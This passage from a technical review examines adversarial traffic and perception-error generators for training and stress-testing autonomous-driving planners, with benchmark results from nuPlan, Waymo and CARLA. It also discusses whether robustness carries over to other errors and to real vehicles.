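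Nie and colleagues then freeze the adversary and retrain the planner on three versions of each scene, with no attacker, one attacker, or two. They measure regret, which is the original planner's score under an attack minus the new planner's score under the same attack, so that the scene's general difficulty doesn't affect the comparison. The training gives extra weight to whichever attack causes more regret by using conditional value at risk, which averages over only the worst fraction of possible outcomes. For example, if the two-car attack has a probability of 20% and the larger regret, averaging over the worst 40% gives it a weight of 50% instead of 20%. The training also penalizes the planner for scoring worse or behaving very differently in normal traffic.

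The tests use nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded drives, and InterPlan, which has more demanding interactions. Scores run from 0 to 100. The other vehicles in nuPlan either replay their recorded movements or react to the planner.

| Test | Plan-R1 | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| nuPlan, hard scenes, replayed traffic | 77.45 | 80.05 |
| nuPlan, hard scenes, reactive traffic | 77.20 | 78.48 |
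| nuPlan, random scenes, replayed traffic | 91.23 | 91.24 |
| nuPlan, random scenes, reactive traffic | 90.04 | 90.71 |
| InterPlan, all scenes | 56.64 | 58.74 |
| InterPlan, rare situations | 34.89 | 40.70 |

The gain in hard scenes with replayed traffic is much larger than the variation between training runs (standard deviation 0.40 over three runs), and scores in random scenes did not fall. But PDM-Closed, a planner with hand-written rules, still scored well above the retrained planner, with 69.64 on InterPlan overall and 45.93 in InterPlan's rare situations.

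The gain depended heavily on how training used the adversarial traffic, not just on including it. Two versions trained without the extra weight on the worse attack scored 76.80 and 77.40 in the hard scenes with replayed traffic, slightly below the original planner. A version trained without the penalties for changed behaviour in normal traffic scored 80.20 in those scenes but only 88.60 in random scenes with reactive traffic.

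The adversary also reduced planners' progress more than it increased their collisions. When Nie and colleagues ran it against seven planners, including the retrained one, the progress score fell by 4.6 points on average and the collision score by only 0.4. Two planners had slightly fewer collisions in the adversarial traffic than in normal traffic. Zero-sum adversaries that alter observations have a similar weakness.

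### Retraining on generated collisions

The Adv-BMT experiment tested more directly whether training on crashes prevents them. Liu, Peng and colleagues took 500 recorded scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and added one collision version of each. They used the TD3 algorithm to train planners on the combined set for a million steps in the MetaDrive simulator, with eight runs per method. The table gives the share of episodes with a collision in 100 new recorded scenes and in 100 scenes with Adv-BMT's attackers.

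| Source of the added collisions | Recorded scenes | Adv-BMT scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 30% |
| CAT | 14% | 29% |
| STRIVE | 13% | 29% |
| SEAL | 12% | 31% |
| Adv-BMT | 11% | 25% |

Training with Adv-BMT's collisions reduced crashes by about a fifth in ordinary scenes and a sixth in adversarial ones, and the planners completed slightly more of their routes. Planners trained on collisions from three older generators, CAT, STRIVE and SEAL, did no better against Adv-BMT's attackers than planners trained on recorded traffic alone. This second result matters more for the transfer premise, because it shows that training on one kind of dangerous traffic gave almost no protection against another.

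SCENGE trained a planner with SAC on eight types of traffic situation, using eight routes for each, and tested it on two further routes for each. The planner crashed in 3.1% of test scenes, compared with 4.3% for a planner trained with ChatScene, the best earlier method, and 13.5% to 21.6% for planners trained with four others. The paper's text describes the 3.1% as a reduction in the collision rate, but its table lists it as the rate itself. If the test used ten scenes per route, as SCENGE's other tests did, the lead over ChatScene is only about two crashes in 160. The table includes no planner without adversarial training, so it doesn't show how much the training helped. Ordinary planners crashed in 82% of SCENGE's scenarios, which suggests a large effect if the test scenes were similar.

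Liu, Guo and colleagues also claim that the robustness "transfers effectively to real-world perception data". They selected 140 segments of nuScenes, about 2,700 images, with hidden risks such as a pedestrian standing by the road. The retrained planner's output was 21.7% closer to the path the recorded car had taken, which they interpret as safer and more stable driving.

That conclusion goes well beyond the measurement. The images were recorded in advance, so nothing the planner did could cause or prevent a crash. Distance from a human driver's path is a poor measure of safety. If the driver passed the pedestrian at 10 m/s and the planner slowed to 7 m/s for three seconds, the planner would end up 9 metres from the recorded position and score worse even though it drove more carefully. The comparison does not include a planner given the same amount of extra training in ordinary traffic, so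 the improvement may not come from the adversarial scenarios at all. The test description also leaves out how a planner trained in simulation received the photographs. If detection software turned them into an object list, its errors would matter, but the result does not show how many there were or how the planner handled them.

SCENGE also tested a real car on a closed road. In 11 of 15 runs, the car failed to react in time to a pedestrian emerging from behind an obstacle. This shows that the scenarios are hard for a real vehicle, but not whether training on them helps, because the experiment did not retrain the car.

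### Crashes that no planner could avoid

An adversary rewarded for collisions may create situations that nobody could survive, such as a car swerving into the planner's side from the next lane. Whatever the planner does, it receives much the same penalty, so the learning algorithm has nothing to tell it which action was better. Mei and colleagues argue that such scenarios push a planner towards excessive caution or make training collapse. They call a scenario φ solvable if

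max_π J(π, φ) ≥ δ

where J is the total reward that policy π earns in the scenario and δ is a minimum standard of safety. At least one policy, in other words, must be able to get through.

No one can try every policy, so AlignADV uses a single rule-based expert to judge whether a scenario is solvable. The expert is given the upcoming positions of every other vehicle. It brakes for threats ahead or at the side, and accelerates away from threats behind if the road is clear. A scenario counts as solvable if the expert avoids a collision and completes at least 85% of the route. This test can reject solvable scenarios because the expert never swerves to avoid a crash.

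For each recorded scene, the generator proposes 32 paths for an attacking vehicle, and the expert drives against each one. Mei and colleagues then fine-tune the generator to favour paths the expert survived over those it did not, using direct preference optimization, a method developed for language models. The number of unsolvable paths fell from 606 to 20 out of roughly 15,000, while the average shortest time to collision stayed at about 0.58 seconds. Only 4% of paths were unsolvable before fine-tuning, but they may have been more common in training because the adversary favours the paths most likely to cause a crash.

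AlignADV also selects which scenarios to train on. A separate network predicts the probability p that the current planner will succeed in a scenario, based on how the planner acts in 149 standard situations and in moments from that scenario. Training samples scenarios in proportion to 1 − p. Without the solvability check, crashes that no planner can avoid would always receive the highest weight, because their p is zero.

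| Training scenarios | Crashes, recorded traffic | Crashes, adversarial traffic | Route completed, recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 18.65% | 40.31% | 73.69% |
| Ordinary adversary (CAT) | 15.95% | 35.77% | 75.73% |
| Solvable adversary | 14.79% | 33.27% | 77.84% |
| Solvable adversary, chosen by 1 − p | 11.80% | 31.37% | 79.30% |

The complete method needed 40.6% fewer training steps than the ordinary adversary to bring the crash rate in recorded traffic below 16%. Removing unsolvable scenarios accounts for only 1.16 points of the drop in that rate, which is less than the variation between training runs, so choosing scenarios by predicted difficulty may have mattered more. Even the best planner, given correct information about the traffic, crashed in more than one in ten ordinary nine-second scenes.

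### Adversaries fitted to one planner

Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes*, choose where an extra vehicle starts and where it is heading, without changing how the other drivers behave. Their generator, AdvScene, learns from simulated drives which placements cause trouble for a particular planner. It rejects scenes with a collision in the first second, because the planner would have no time to respond. Across 12 combinations of planner and traffic, the rate of collisions in which the planner's car drove into something rose from 0.15% with recorded starting positions to 0.97% with AdvScene's.

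Wu and colleagues tuned the generator separately for each combination. They report, without giving figures, that it mainly finds the weaknesses of one planner and does not transfer to unseen ones. The adversarial world model transferred better. It lowered the scores of all seven planners, though Plan-R1, the planner it had trained against, lost more (4.2 points) than the five unrelated planners (2.4 on average).

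An adversary trained against one version of a planner may miss the new weaknesses of a retrained version, whether the adversary controls traffic or alters observations. Nie and colleagues trained their traffic adversary against the original Plan-R1 and retrained the planner once, so the adversary never adapted to the retrained planner. Liu, Peng and colleagues tested adaptation by generating new attacks from the planner's recent driving. Training with adaptive attacks from either Adv-BMT or CAT lowered the collision rate in Adv-BMT's scenes to 22%, compared with 25% for Adv-BMT and 29% for CAT when the attacks were fixed. Compared with training on fixed CAT attacks, making those attacks adaptive reduced collisions more than switching to fixed Adv-BMT attacks did.

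### From hard traffic to faulty perception

Most of these planners received ground truth as input. In the adversarial world model, the planner chooses its movements from the true state of the simulated scene. AlignADV calls its planner end-to-end, but that planner receives the true positions and speeds of other vehicles, as do the planners that AdvScene attacks. The Adv-BMT planner probably had correct input as well, since MetaDrive normally calculates observations from true positions and the description of the training mentions no added errors. SCENGE's description does not specify what its SAC planner received, which matters because SCENGE deliberately blocks the line of sight. If the simulator still reported a pedestrian hidden from view, the planner got no practice with late detection.

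The best argument for a side benefit is based on braking distance. Suppose two cars are travelling at 25 m/s and the planner's car can brake at 6 m/s². If an adversary makes the car in front brake at 8 m/s², the planner needs a gap of about 15.5 metres to stop safely, allowing a tenth of a second to respond. In ordinary traffic, where the car in front brakes at no more than 6 m/s², the same gap lets the planner start braking half a second later than usual. It could therefore tolerate a short perception delay, even if it never encountered one in training, but not a long delay. If the car in front vanished from the list as it began to brake and stayed missing for 1.73 seconds, the average dropout in Turlej's model, the planner would need a gap of about 46 metres.

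There is some evidence that adversarial training produces this kind of caution. In the world model's normal traffic, the retrained planner had a better collision score than Plan-R1 (93.4 against 89.2) and a lower progress score (83.6 against 87.9). Nie and colleagues also show cases where it reacted earlier and avoided a crash. Emergency reactions could also carry over to perception errors. When a car is first detected only 20 metres ahead, the object list looks much as it would if the car had just cut in, and braking hard is right in both cases.

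A phantom can produce the same list as a real car that suddenly appears ahead. With ground truth, such a car is always real, so training in dangerous traffic rewards the planner for reacting at once. A planner without memory cannot tell the two apart, so if it learns to react harder to real cars, it will also react harder to phantoms. Turlej's planner trained on ground truth already swerved into barriers to avoid phantoms, and training against sudden cut-ins could make this worse.

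Such a planner may also learn to rely on details that real perception cannot supply. A car travelling at 20 m/s that turns 2 degrees towards the planner's lane drifts sideways at 0.7 m/s, an early sign of a cut-in. With exact input, braking in response is a good policy. If the reported heading can be wrong by 2 degrees, the planner will brake for cars that are driving straight and miss some that are cutting in.

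Better training methods may even shrink the side benefit. AlignADV removes scenarios partly because they make planners too cautious, and the adversarial world model penalizes changes in normal driving. Both aims make sense if perception is perfect, but perception also fails in normal traffic, where the extra gap would be useful. AlignADV's expert also has perfect perception, so a scenario it can solve can be unsolvable for a real car. For example, a car travelling at 15 m/s and braking at 7 m/s² needs about 16 metres to stop, so it can avoid a vehicle that pulls out and blocks the road 20 metres ahead. If it detects the vehicle half a second late, only 12.5 metres remain and the crash is unavoidable.

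These experiments did not test the retrained planners on object lists with known errors, so they cannot separate the benefit of caution from the harm of trusting exact positions. A suitable experiment would train one planner in ordinary traffic and another against an adversary, both on ground truth, and adjust the reward so that both kept similar gaps and speeds. Testing each planner with late detections, position errors and phantom objects, one type at a time, would show what the adversary had added beyond caution. If the adversarially trained planner did better with late detections but worse with phantoms, both arguments would be right, and the value of the training would depend on which error the car's perception system makes more often.

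## Searching for dangerous traffic and perception errors together

Most adversarial training covers either dangerous traffic or perception errors, but a car on the road can face both at once. Suppose an automated car is travelling at 25 m/s when a car travelling at 15 m/s moves into its lane 12 metres ahead. If the planner immediately brakes at 6 m/s², the gap shrinks by 8.3 metres before the speeds match, so the cars don't touch. If perception misses the other car for the first half second, only 7 metres remain when braking begins, and the automated car hits it at a relative speed of 4 m/s. The same half-second miss would not cause a collision if the slower car were 60 metres ahead.

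Random training seldom produces this combination. The error model that Turlej built for training omits a given vehicle about 1.7% of the time. If a cut-in this tight occurred once in 1,000 episodes, the car would be missing at the critical moment in about one episode in 60,000. A search program can look for the combination directly by choosing both how other cars move and what the planner receives about them. So far, researchers have mainly used such programs to test finished planners.

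### Turlej's scenario generator

Turlej's thesis describes a generator that searches for dangerous traffic and perception errors together. It uses an optimizer instead of an opponent trained by reinforcement learning, because an opponent that has found one way to cause a crash may keep repeating it.

The generator describes a scenario with a list of numbers, q, which set the steering and acceleration of the surrounding vehicles over several seconds. It then repeats four steps:

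1. A simple model of vehicle motion turns q into a path for each vehicle.
2. The planner under test drives through the scene until a collision or the time limit.
3. The generator calculates a weighted sum of costs, f(q) = Σ wⱼCⱼ(q), which is lower for more dangerous scenes.
4. Particle swarm optimization, which moves a group of candidate solutions towards the best ones found so far, proposes new values for q.

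This procedure doesn't need the planner's gradients, so it works with any planner that can run in the simulation. The table lists the costs.

| Cost term | What the generator looks for | Size of weight |
|---|---|---|
| Front collision | The planner's car drives into another vehicle | 15 |
| Rear collision | Another vehicle hits the planner's car while it is braking | 1 |
| Time to collision | A short time to impact if every vehicle keeps its current acceleration | 2 |
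| Distance | Another vehicle comes close | 0.3 |
| Similarity | The scenario differs from those already found | 1 |

Front collisions count most because the car that drives into another is more likely to be at fault. The distance term guides the optimizer at the start of the search, when the vehicles are far apart and small changes to q leave the collision costs at zero.

Some of the signs printed in the thesis contradict these aims. Minimizing the total with the printed values would favour milder front collisions, longer times to collision and repeats of earlier scenarios. The generator did find a variety of collisions, so the code presumably used the opposite signs.

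The vehicles must also obey physical limits. Their acceleration stays between −4 and 4 m/s², and their steering angle within 0.125, which is about 7 degrees if the unit is radians.

To add perception errors, the generator uses a second list of numbers to describe each vehicle's reported state as a smooth curve over time. The planner receives the reported state, while the simulator moves the vehicle along its true path. One more cost keeps the errors small:

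C_error = Σᵢ ∫ ‖sᵢ − ŝᵢ‖₁ dt

where sᵢ is the true state of vehicle i, ŝᵢ is its reported state, and the double bars add up the absolute differences. A position error of 1 metre that lasts four seconds costs as much as an error of 4 metres that lasts one second. The generator therefore looks for small errors that still cause a crash.

These smooth errors resemble the drifting values in Turlej's training model, but the generator doesn't create missed or phantom vehicles, so it could not have found the cut-in crash described above. For simplicity, the thesis assumes that missed and phantom vehicles have no significant effect. It acknowledges that this is rarely true of real systems and suggests adding these errors with the sensor models used in training.

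### What the generator found

Turlej ran the generator only against the planner trained on ground truth. In an earlier hand-written test, this planner braked and changed lanes to avoid a car that cut in and slowed sharply, so it could handle at least some emergencies.

The first experiment used correct perception. The planner's car drove at 25 m/s in the middle of three lanes, with one adversarial car about 40 metres ahead on the right and another about 30 metres behind on the left. All 20 generated scenarios ended in a collision. In one, the front car cut in suddenly, and the planner swerved left into the path of the car accelerating from behind. In another, the front car moved only partway into the lane, and the planner did not react. The thesis suggests that the training traffic may have contained only quick lane changes, so the planner had rarely encountered a car between lanes.

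The second experiment added position errors. The planner's car started at 10 m/s on a merging lane that ended after about 60 metres. One adversarial car was travelling at the same speed on the road the planner's car had to join. The generator again produced 20 scenarios.

In one of these, the other car braked moderately while near the middle of its lane. Its reported position drifted sideways, from about 1.5 metres on one side of the true position to 1 metre on the other. The planner merged as soon as it could and hit the car. Turlej suggests the drift made the other car seem to be changing lanes, but the planner receives only the current object list, so it could not detect the drift, and the generator had not altered the car's heading. More likely, the planner had learned to treat any car away from the centre of its lane as changing lanes.

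In another scenario, the planner merged safely and moved to the left lane. The other car then accelerated and slowly changed lanes into it, but its reported position was off by about 1 metre to one side, and the planner did not react. The thesis suggests that the error made the lane change seem slower than it was, and notes that delays or a badly tuned filter could cause a similar error in a real car.

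The perception error may not have been necessary for this crash, because the same planner had failed to react to a slow cut-in with perfect perception. Replaying the traffic with correct positions, and then the errors in harmless traffic, would test this. If neither replay caused a crash, the failure required both the traffic and the errors. The thesis does not report such replays, although they would be easy to run because the other vehicles follow fixed paths whatever the planner does. It also omits the weight on the error cost, so it is unclear how strongly the generator favoured small errors.

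Turlej had also trained two planners on perception errors but did not run the generator against them. That test would have shown whether random training had already removed these weaknesses. The thesis also notes that an engineer has to set the starting positions by hand, and that some vehicles behave as if their drivers were trying to cause an accident. It proposes penalizing sudden manoeuvres, or training a network on recorded traffic to recognize plausible paths.

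### Searching for the most likely crash

A small error is not necessarily a likely one. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, searched for the most likely crash at a pedestrian crossing. At each step, their search sets six numbers for each pedestrian: two for acceleration, two for the error in reported position and two for the error in reported speed. The search pays a cost of

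log(1 + M)

where M, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far these numbers are from their expected values relative to their normal variation. This puts unusual movement and unusual sensor errors on the same scale, so the search can trade one for the other. A run without a collision costs 10,000 points plus 1,000 for each metre between the car and the nearest pedestrian at the end.

Koren and colleagues compared Monte Carlo tree search and reinforcement learning as ways to search for crashes. Reinforcement learning found crashes that were more likely to occur, and it needed fewer simulation steps. But the planner under test followed simple rules and ignored pedestrians until they were in the road, and the search exploited this weakness. A pedestrian stepping quickly off the kerb could cause such a crash even with perfect sensors, so these results don't show that combining pedestrian movement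 with sensor errors mattered.

The penalty for unlikely errors also treats sensor errors at successive steps as independent, so the search penalises a persistent error again at every step. A pedestrian reported a metre from the true position for two seconds would therefore count as extremely unlikely, although one misaligned sensor could cause the whole error. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) and *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) use the same combination of pedestrian movement and sensor noise, also for testing.

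### Plausible errors in recorded traffic

Hanselmann and colleagues left the traffic unchanged and searched only for perception errors. Their model, EMPERROR, turns 32 random numbers per object into errors typical of a particular detector. To attack a planner, they started with each number's average and adjusted the numbers in up to 100 gradient steps to bring the planned path closer to another road user. No number could move more than κ standard deviations from its average, and a penalty discouraged unlikely values. They tried up to five times per scene, targeting a different road user each time.

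The planner learned by copying human drivers, not by reinforcement learning. It uses the object list and a map to plan the car's path for the next three seconds. Hanselmann and colleagues trained a separate version on the output of each of the three detectors, so each version's training data included ordinary errors from the detector used in its test. The table gives the share of scenes in which the planned path hit something.

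| Detector | Real detector output | EMPERROR, no attack | κ = 1 | κ = 2 | κ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 3.40% | 3.56% | 4.27% | 5.09% | 5.88% |
| BEVFormer | 3.20% | 3.36% | 4.47% | 5.27% | 6.20% |
| StreamPETR | 3.40% | 3.58% | 4.77% | 5.35% | 6.28% |

The paper's headline increase of up to 85% is for BEVFormer, whose collision rate rose from 3.36% to 6.20%. In absolute terms, that is fewer than three extra collisions per 100 scenes. The attacks mostly affected the planned speed, for example by causing acceleration in stationary traffic or sudden braking.

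The limit of three standard deviations still allows combinations of random numbers that would almost never occur by chance. A single number stays within the limit 99.7% of the time, but an attack can push many numbers towards it at once. Hanselmann and colleagues compared the errors in successful attacks with DETR3D's real errors and found them similar or smaller. This makes the individual errors plausible but doesn't show how often they would occur together in the harmful pattern.

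The test also stops after one plan. A real car would update its plan a fraction of a second later, using a new object list. The planner could then correct its mistake if the error had disappeared, but the car might crash if the error persisted. The collision figures therefore measure dangerous plans, and a test with continuous driving could give higher or lower rates.

### Good perception scores before a crash

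Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, followed the car over whole drives in CARLA. They attacked two planners without using knowledge of their internals. One computes its path by optimization, and the other follows a fixed path and adjusts its speed by a formula. Neither was trained with reinforcement learning. A tracker smoothed the detections before they reached the planner and kept an undetected car on its list for up to a second.

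The first stage of the search removes each car from perception for the whole drive to find which absences cause a collision. For each of these cars, it then finds the shortest gap in detection that still causes one. The second stage restores some of the missing detections but adds small errors in position and heading. It keeps a change if the perception score rises and the planner still fails.

The table shows the results when the search used a score that penalizes long gaps in detection.

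| Driving task | Missed detections after stage 1 | Missed detections after stage 2 | Average position error after stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a car | 172 of 465 | 63 of 473 | 0.55 m |
| Following an overtaking car | 69 of 682 | 35 of 709 | 0.05 m |
| Overtaking | 63 of 341 | 2 of 341 | 0.21 m |
| Right turn | 70 of 817 | 6 of 813 | 0.14 m |
| Left turn | 48 of 378 | 1 of 384 | 0.12 m |

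In the left turn, one missed detection and some errors in position and heading were enough to cause a crash. Most of the attacks received better perception scores than 99% of the real detector's results on nuScenes, so a developer who judged the perception system by its score alone would have rated it excellent despite errors that led to a collision.

The average position errors understate the errors the planner received at critical moments, because the search concentrated them where the cars were close together. If only 20 of the 383 successful detections in the left turn had position errors, an average of 0.12 metres across all 383 would mean an average of about 2.3 metres across those 20. In some attacks, the search also misled the tracker by shifting a car's reported position over several updates.

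Before the attacks, Sadeghi and colleagues adjusted the system until it completed 100 runs of each task without a collision, with random errors drawn from a model fitted to the detector. This is a weak guarantee, because 100 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence. Under the same error model, the attacks were also more likely than at least 95% of the recordings used for comparison.

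### Why random noise rarely finds these errors

Sadeghi and colleagues then tested how precise the errors had to be to cause failures. They randomly removed or restored detections and added noise to the reported positions. The share of runs that ended in failure fell quickly, while the perception score fell more slowly. They concluded that the harmful inputs were relatively isolated, surrounded by harmless inputs of similar quality.

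An input can be likely by this measure and still almost never occur, because the model scores one exact sequence of errors. The chance of a crash depends on how many similar sequences also cause one. Suppose a crash requires ten successive position errors, each among the most likely 10% of errors. If the errors are independent, all ten meet this condition in only one of every 10 billion sequences. The 300 million samples used to train *CaRL* contain 30 million sequences of ten, so training a planner on that much random noise would almost certainly never produce this crash.

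If one error lasts for all ten updates and is harmful throughout, the probability rises to one in ten, so training on time-correlated errors should find some of these failures. There may also be a great many harmful sequences, each rare. Sadeghi and colleagues say that the combined probability of these sequences cannot be computed in practice, so their results do not show how often a real car would crash this way.

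The search itself causes part of the isolation. It keeps improving perception as long as the planner still fails, so it ends close to the boundary between failure and safety, where many small random changes will prevent the failure. If missing a car for 1.2 seconds is barely enough to cause a crash, restoring one detection may prevent it, but missing the car for two or three seconds would probably cause it too. The harmful region may therefore be large, even if only the errors at its edge cause a crash while keeping a high perception score. Random training with long dropouts can reach such a region more easily than the isolation test suggests.

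The shape of the harmful region also affects how broadly retraining helps. If the planner fails whenever a car is missing for longer than 1.2 seconds, a few examples of such gaps could teach it to keep more distance, which would help with many similar errors. If it fails only for one unusual sequence, training on that sequence may correct that failure without fixing other weaknesses. The only way to find out how broadly retraining helped is to run a new search against the retrained planner.

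### From finding failures to training on them

None of these testing studies fed the errors it found back into training. Turlej proposes doing so, with new scenarios for each version of the planner, and expects this to make the planner more robust to perception errors. New scenarios are important because the other vehicles in this generator follow fixed paths, so a retrained planner could pass an old test simply by arriving a second later, after the dangerous car has moved on.

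As with dangerous traffic, training on a failure is useful only if the planner could have avoided it. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues, 2020) proposes methods for separating avoidable from unavoidable collisions, so that developers can concentrate on the planner's own defects. When perception is faulty, whether a collision was avoidable depends on what information the planner had. In the cut-in example, a planner with correct input could avoid the crash by braking at once, but a planner without memory, whose list shows an empty lane, has no reason to brake until the car appears on the list.

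Two studies trained planners on both kinds of disturbance, although neither describes an adversary that steers individual cars. In one, by He and others (published online in 2022), the planner merges from a motorway on-ramp. An adversarial agent learns to disturb the environment, while a separate attack changes the planner's observations to alter its decisions as much as possible. The abstract mentions changes in road grip as an example of environmental uncertainty and reports that the planner compared well with competitive alternatives at three traffic densities. *How Simulation Helps Autonomous Driving* (2023), a survey, describes the study's adversary as a model of the road environment that constrains how vehicles behave.

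The 2024 method of He and colleagues, which also includes a safety mask, trains one adversary network to produce both disturbances. Its training objective is

J = (α − 1)J_obs + αJ_dyn

where α is between 0 and 1. The adversary minimizes J. J_obs measures how much false observations change the planner's action probabilities. J_dyn is an average of the planner's estimated rewards for its five possible actions, with weights chosen by the adversary. To minimize it, the adversary puts most of the weight on the worst action. This makes the planner's training more pessimistic, but it doesn't make a nearby car cut in. The surrounding cars follow ordinary rules in SUMO.

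Within a single step, the objective also doesn't reward this adversary for coordinating its two disturbances. J_obs depends only on the false observations and J_dyn only on the weights, so each can reach its worst value independently. An adversary meant to find the cut-in crash would need a reward that depends on the combined result, such as a point for each collision.

The table summarizes how these studies differ.

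| Study | Disturbance to traffic or environment | Perception errors | Planner | Used in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turlej | Paths of other cars | Drifting positions | Reinforcement learning | No, only proposed |
| Koren and colleagues | Pedestrian movement | Position and speed noise | Hand-written rules | No |
| Hanselmann and colleagues | None | Typical detector errors | Imitation learning | No |
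| Sadeghi and colleagues | None | Missed cars, position, heading | Optimization; speed formula | No |
| He and others, 2022 | Learned environmental disturbance | Altered observations | Reinforcement learning | Yes |
| He and colleagues, 2024 | Weights on estimated rewards | Altered observations | Reinforcement learning | Yes |

A short search for papers from 2025 and 2026 found none that trains a reinforcement-learning planner against an adversary controlling both other vehicles and the errors in the object list, though it may have missed some. The methods it found each cover only one of the two. The adversaries in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* and the IGCARL method of Fan and colleagues change only the planner's input. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains adversarial vehicles with PPO and adds a defence against them.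 *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) uses an adversarial driving environment as a stress test.

The cut-in example shows what joint training could add. Suppose cars travelling at 15 m/s may cut in 12 metres ahead, and the planner can brake at 6 m/s². With perfect perception, it can avoid a collision when passing them at up to 27 m/s, so training against traffic alone would not teach it to drive more slowly than that. If perception may also miss the car for half a second, the highest safe speed falls to about 24.4 m/s. A planner trained on both disturbances could learn to slow to that speed, even if it does not recognize the error when it happens.

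The benefit depends on how long the adversary can hide the car. At 1.73 seconds, the average dropout in Turlej's model, the highest safe speed would fall to about 20.5 m/s. If the adversary could hide the car indefinitely, the planner would be safe only at 15 m/s or less, and could never overtake. Joint training therefore needs a realistic limit on how long perception may miss a vehicle during a dangerous manoeuvre.

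## Whether robustness carries over to other errors and to real vehicles

A real perception system will make some errors that engineers left out of training, however carefully they chose which to include. The transfer premise holds if training still helps with those errors and the benefit carries over from a simulator to a real car.

### From one error model to another

*Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (Keswani and Bhattacharyya, 2025) tests planners on noise that was not part of the training it describes. The planners receive 120 distance readings, like those from a lidar with a 50-metre range, as well as the road edges, the car's own motion and the next ten points of the route. Some also receive a forecast from a second network, which estimates how many steps remain, up to 60, before the car hits something or leaves the road. To train this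 network, the learning program goes through each simulated drive afterwards and labels every moment with the number of steps left before the next such failure.

Keswani and Bhattacharyya added Gaussian noise to the distance readings and ran 500 recorded traffic scenes from the Waymo dataset at each noise level. Each collision or departure from the road added a penalty of 2 points. For planners trained with constrained policy optimization (CPO), which maximizes reward while keeping the expected penalty below a limit, the average penalty rose from about 2 points per scene to more than 10, even at fairly low noise. When the planner also received the forecast, the average stayed below 3 at every noise level.

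Keswani and Bhattacharyya analyse two noise levels in more detail, with standard deviations of 0.01 and 0.1. The readings run from 0 to 1, so these levels correspond to 0.5 and 5 metres if 1 stands for the full 50-metre range. The forecast reduced the variance of the planner's actions by 3.5 percentage points at the lower level and by 79.7 at the higher. They add that the benefit fades once noise overwhelms the signal, but they don't say at what level this happens.

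The forecast may help by giving the planner a summary that changes less than the individual readings do, though it cannot recover information lost to noise because it is computed from the same readings. Part of the benefit may also come from more cautious driving, since without noise the CPO planner with the forecast reached its destination in 82% of scenes, compared with 88% for the one without it. Caution is unlikely to explain the whole benefit, because planners with the forecast also earned higher rewards at low and moderate noise, and the reward depends largely on progress.

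The study covers only Gaussian noise and recommends tests with more realistic sensor faults. Persistent errors could give a different result. Turlej's planner trained on independent noise failed in 27% of episodes when errors were persistent, while the one trained on persistent errors also coped with independent noise.

Adversarial training has also produced some robustness to errors not used in training, for example in IGCARL's test with random noise and CARRL's test with continuous attacks. But both tests, like the training, only changed values in the object list.

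Whether robustness to one kind of perception error carries over to another probably depends on what the planner has learned. At 25 m/s, keeping an extra 12.5 metres from the car ahead gives the planner another half second. That margin absorbs a detection delay of up to half a second or a position error of up to 12.5 metres, regardless of which of the two the planner trained on. It doesn't help with phantom detections, which can appear inside any gap.

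### From perception errors to steering errors

Even with a correct object list, a car may not move exactly as the planner commands, for example because of a crosswind or a misaligned wheel. In *Shift & Drift*, Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026) simulated this by adding noise to the planner's acceleration and steering-rate commands. They tested five existing planners on nuPlan, including the nuPlan version of CaRL, Jaeger and colleagues' reinforcement-learning planner, which was trained on ground truth.

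The noise was either independent at each step or drifting, and the drifting noise came from the same type of process as Turlej's position errors. With the benchmark's settings, a drifting disturbance decays with a time constant of half a second and is, at any moment, about half as large as independent noise of the same nominal strength. But successive disturbances push in the same direction, so at ten updates a second and without correction, the steering angle would wander about one and a half times as far over five seconds as it would with independent noise. The table gives scores out of 100 in replayed traffic, averaged over three runs for the noisy conditions.

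| Planner | Type | No noise | Strongest independent noise | Strongest drifting noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 93.87 | 88.40 | 87.08 |
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written rules | 92.84 | 76.46 | 70.45 |
| PLUTO | Imitation, refined by rules | 92.88 | 67.87 | 63.39 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 89.87 | 63.40 | 52.90 |
| PlanTF | Imitation | 84.27 | 51.97 | 42.69 |

The three imitation-based planners lost 25 to 32 points under the strongest independent noise and 29 to 42 under the strongest drifting noise. CaRL lost 5 to 7 points. In one example with drifting noise, Diffusion Planner slid away from the centre of its lane over several seconds and crossed into oncoming traffic, while CaRL stayed in the middle of its lane.

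Canevaro and colleagues attribute CaRL's resilience to exploration. During training, PPO draws each action at random from the policy's distribution, so the car's action often differs slightly from the policy's most probable one. The car ends up too close to the lane edge or going a little too fast, and it earns more reward if it recovers. An imitation planner learns mostly from states that human drivers reached, which seldom include drifting towards oncoming traffic.

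The explanation is plausible, but the benchmark doesn't show that exploration is the cause. The imitation planners had also trained on some artificially disturbed positions, and CaRL's reward resembles the benchmark's score. Canevaro and colleagues say that separating the effects of the reward, closed-loop training and a flexible policy remains an open problem. One way to separate them would be to let an imitation planner drive in simulation and have an expert correct it in the states it reaches. If it then recovered as well as CaRL, experience of those states would matter more than the reward.

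The result also says little about perception, because exploration is itself a form of noise in the actions. CaRL had in effect practised with errors similar to those in the test. Perception errors enter at a different point. If f is the function that moves the world forward one step, π the policy and s the true state, the two cases are

actuation noise: s_next = f(s, π(s) + n)

perception error: s_next = f(s, π(s + e))

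where n is the disturbance to the command and e the error in the input. When a crosswind pushes the car 30 centimetres to the left, the planner's next input shows the car 30 centimetres to the left, and the planner can steer back. When the lane detection wrongly places the car 30 centimetres to the left, the planner steers 30 centimetres to the right, and its input then shows a perfectly centred car. A planner that corrects its position more precisely will suffer less from the wind, but it will also follow the false position more closely.

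Turlej's experiment supports the distinction. The planner trained on ground truth also learned with PPO, so it had the same kind of exploration, but it failed in 84% of episodes with persistent perception errors.

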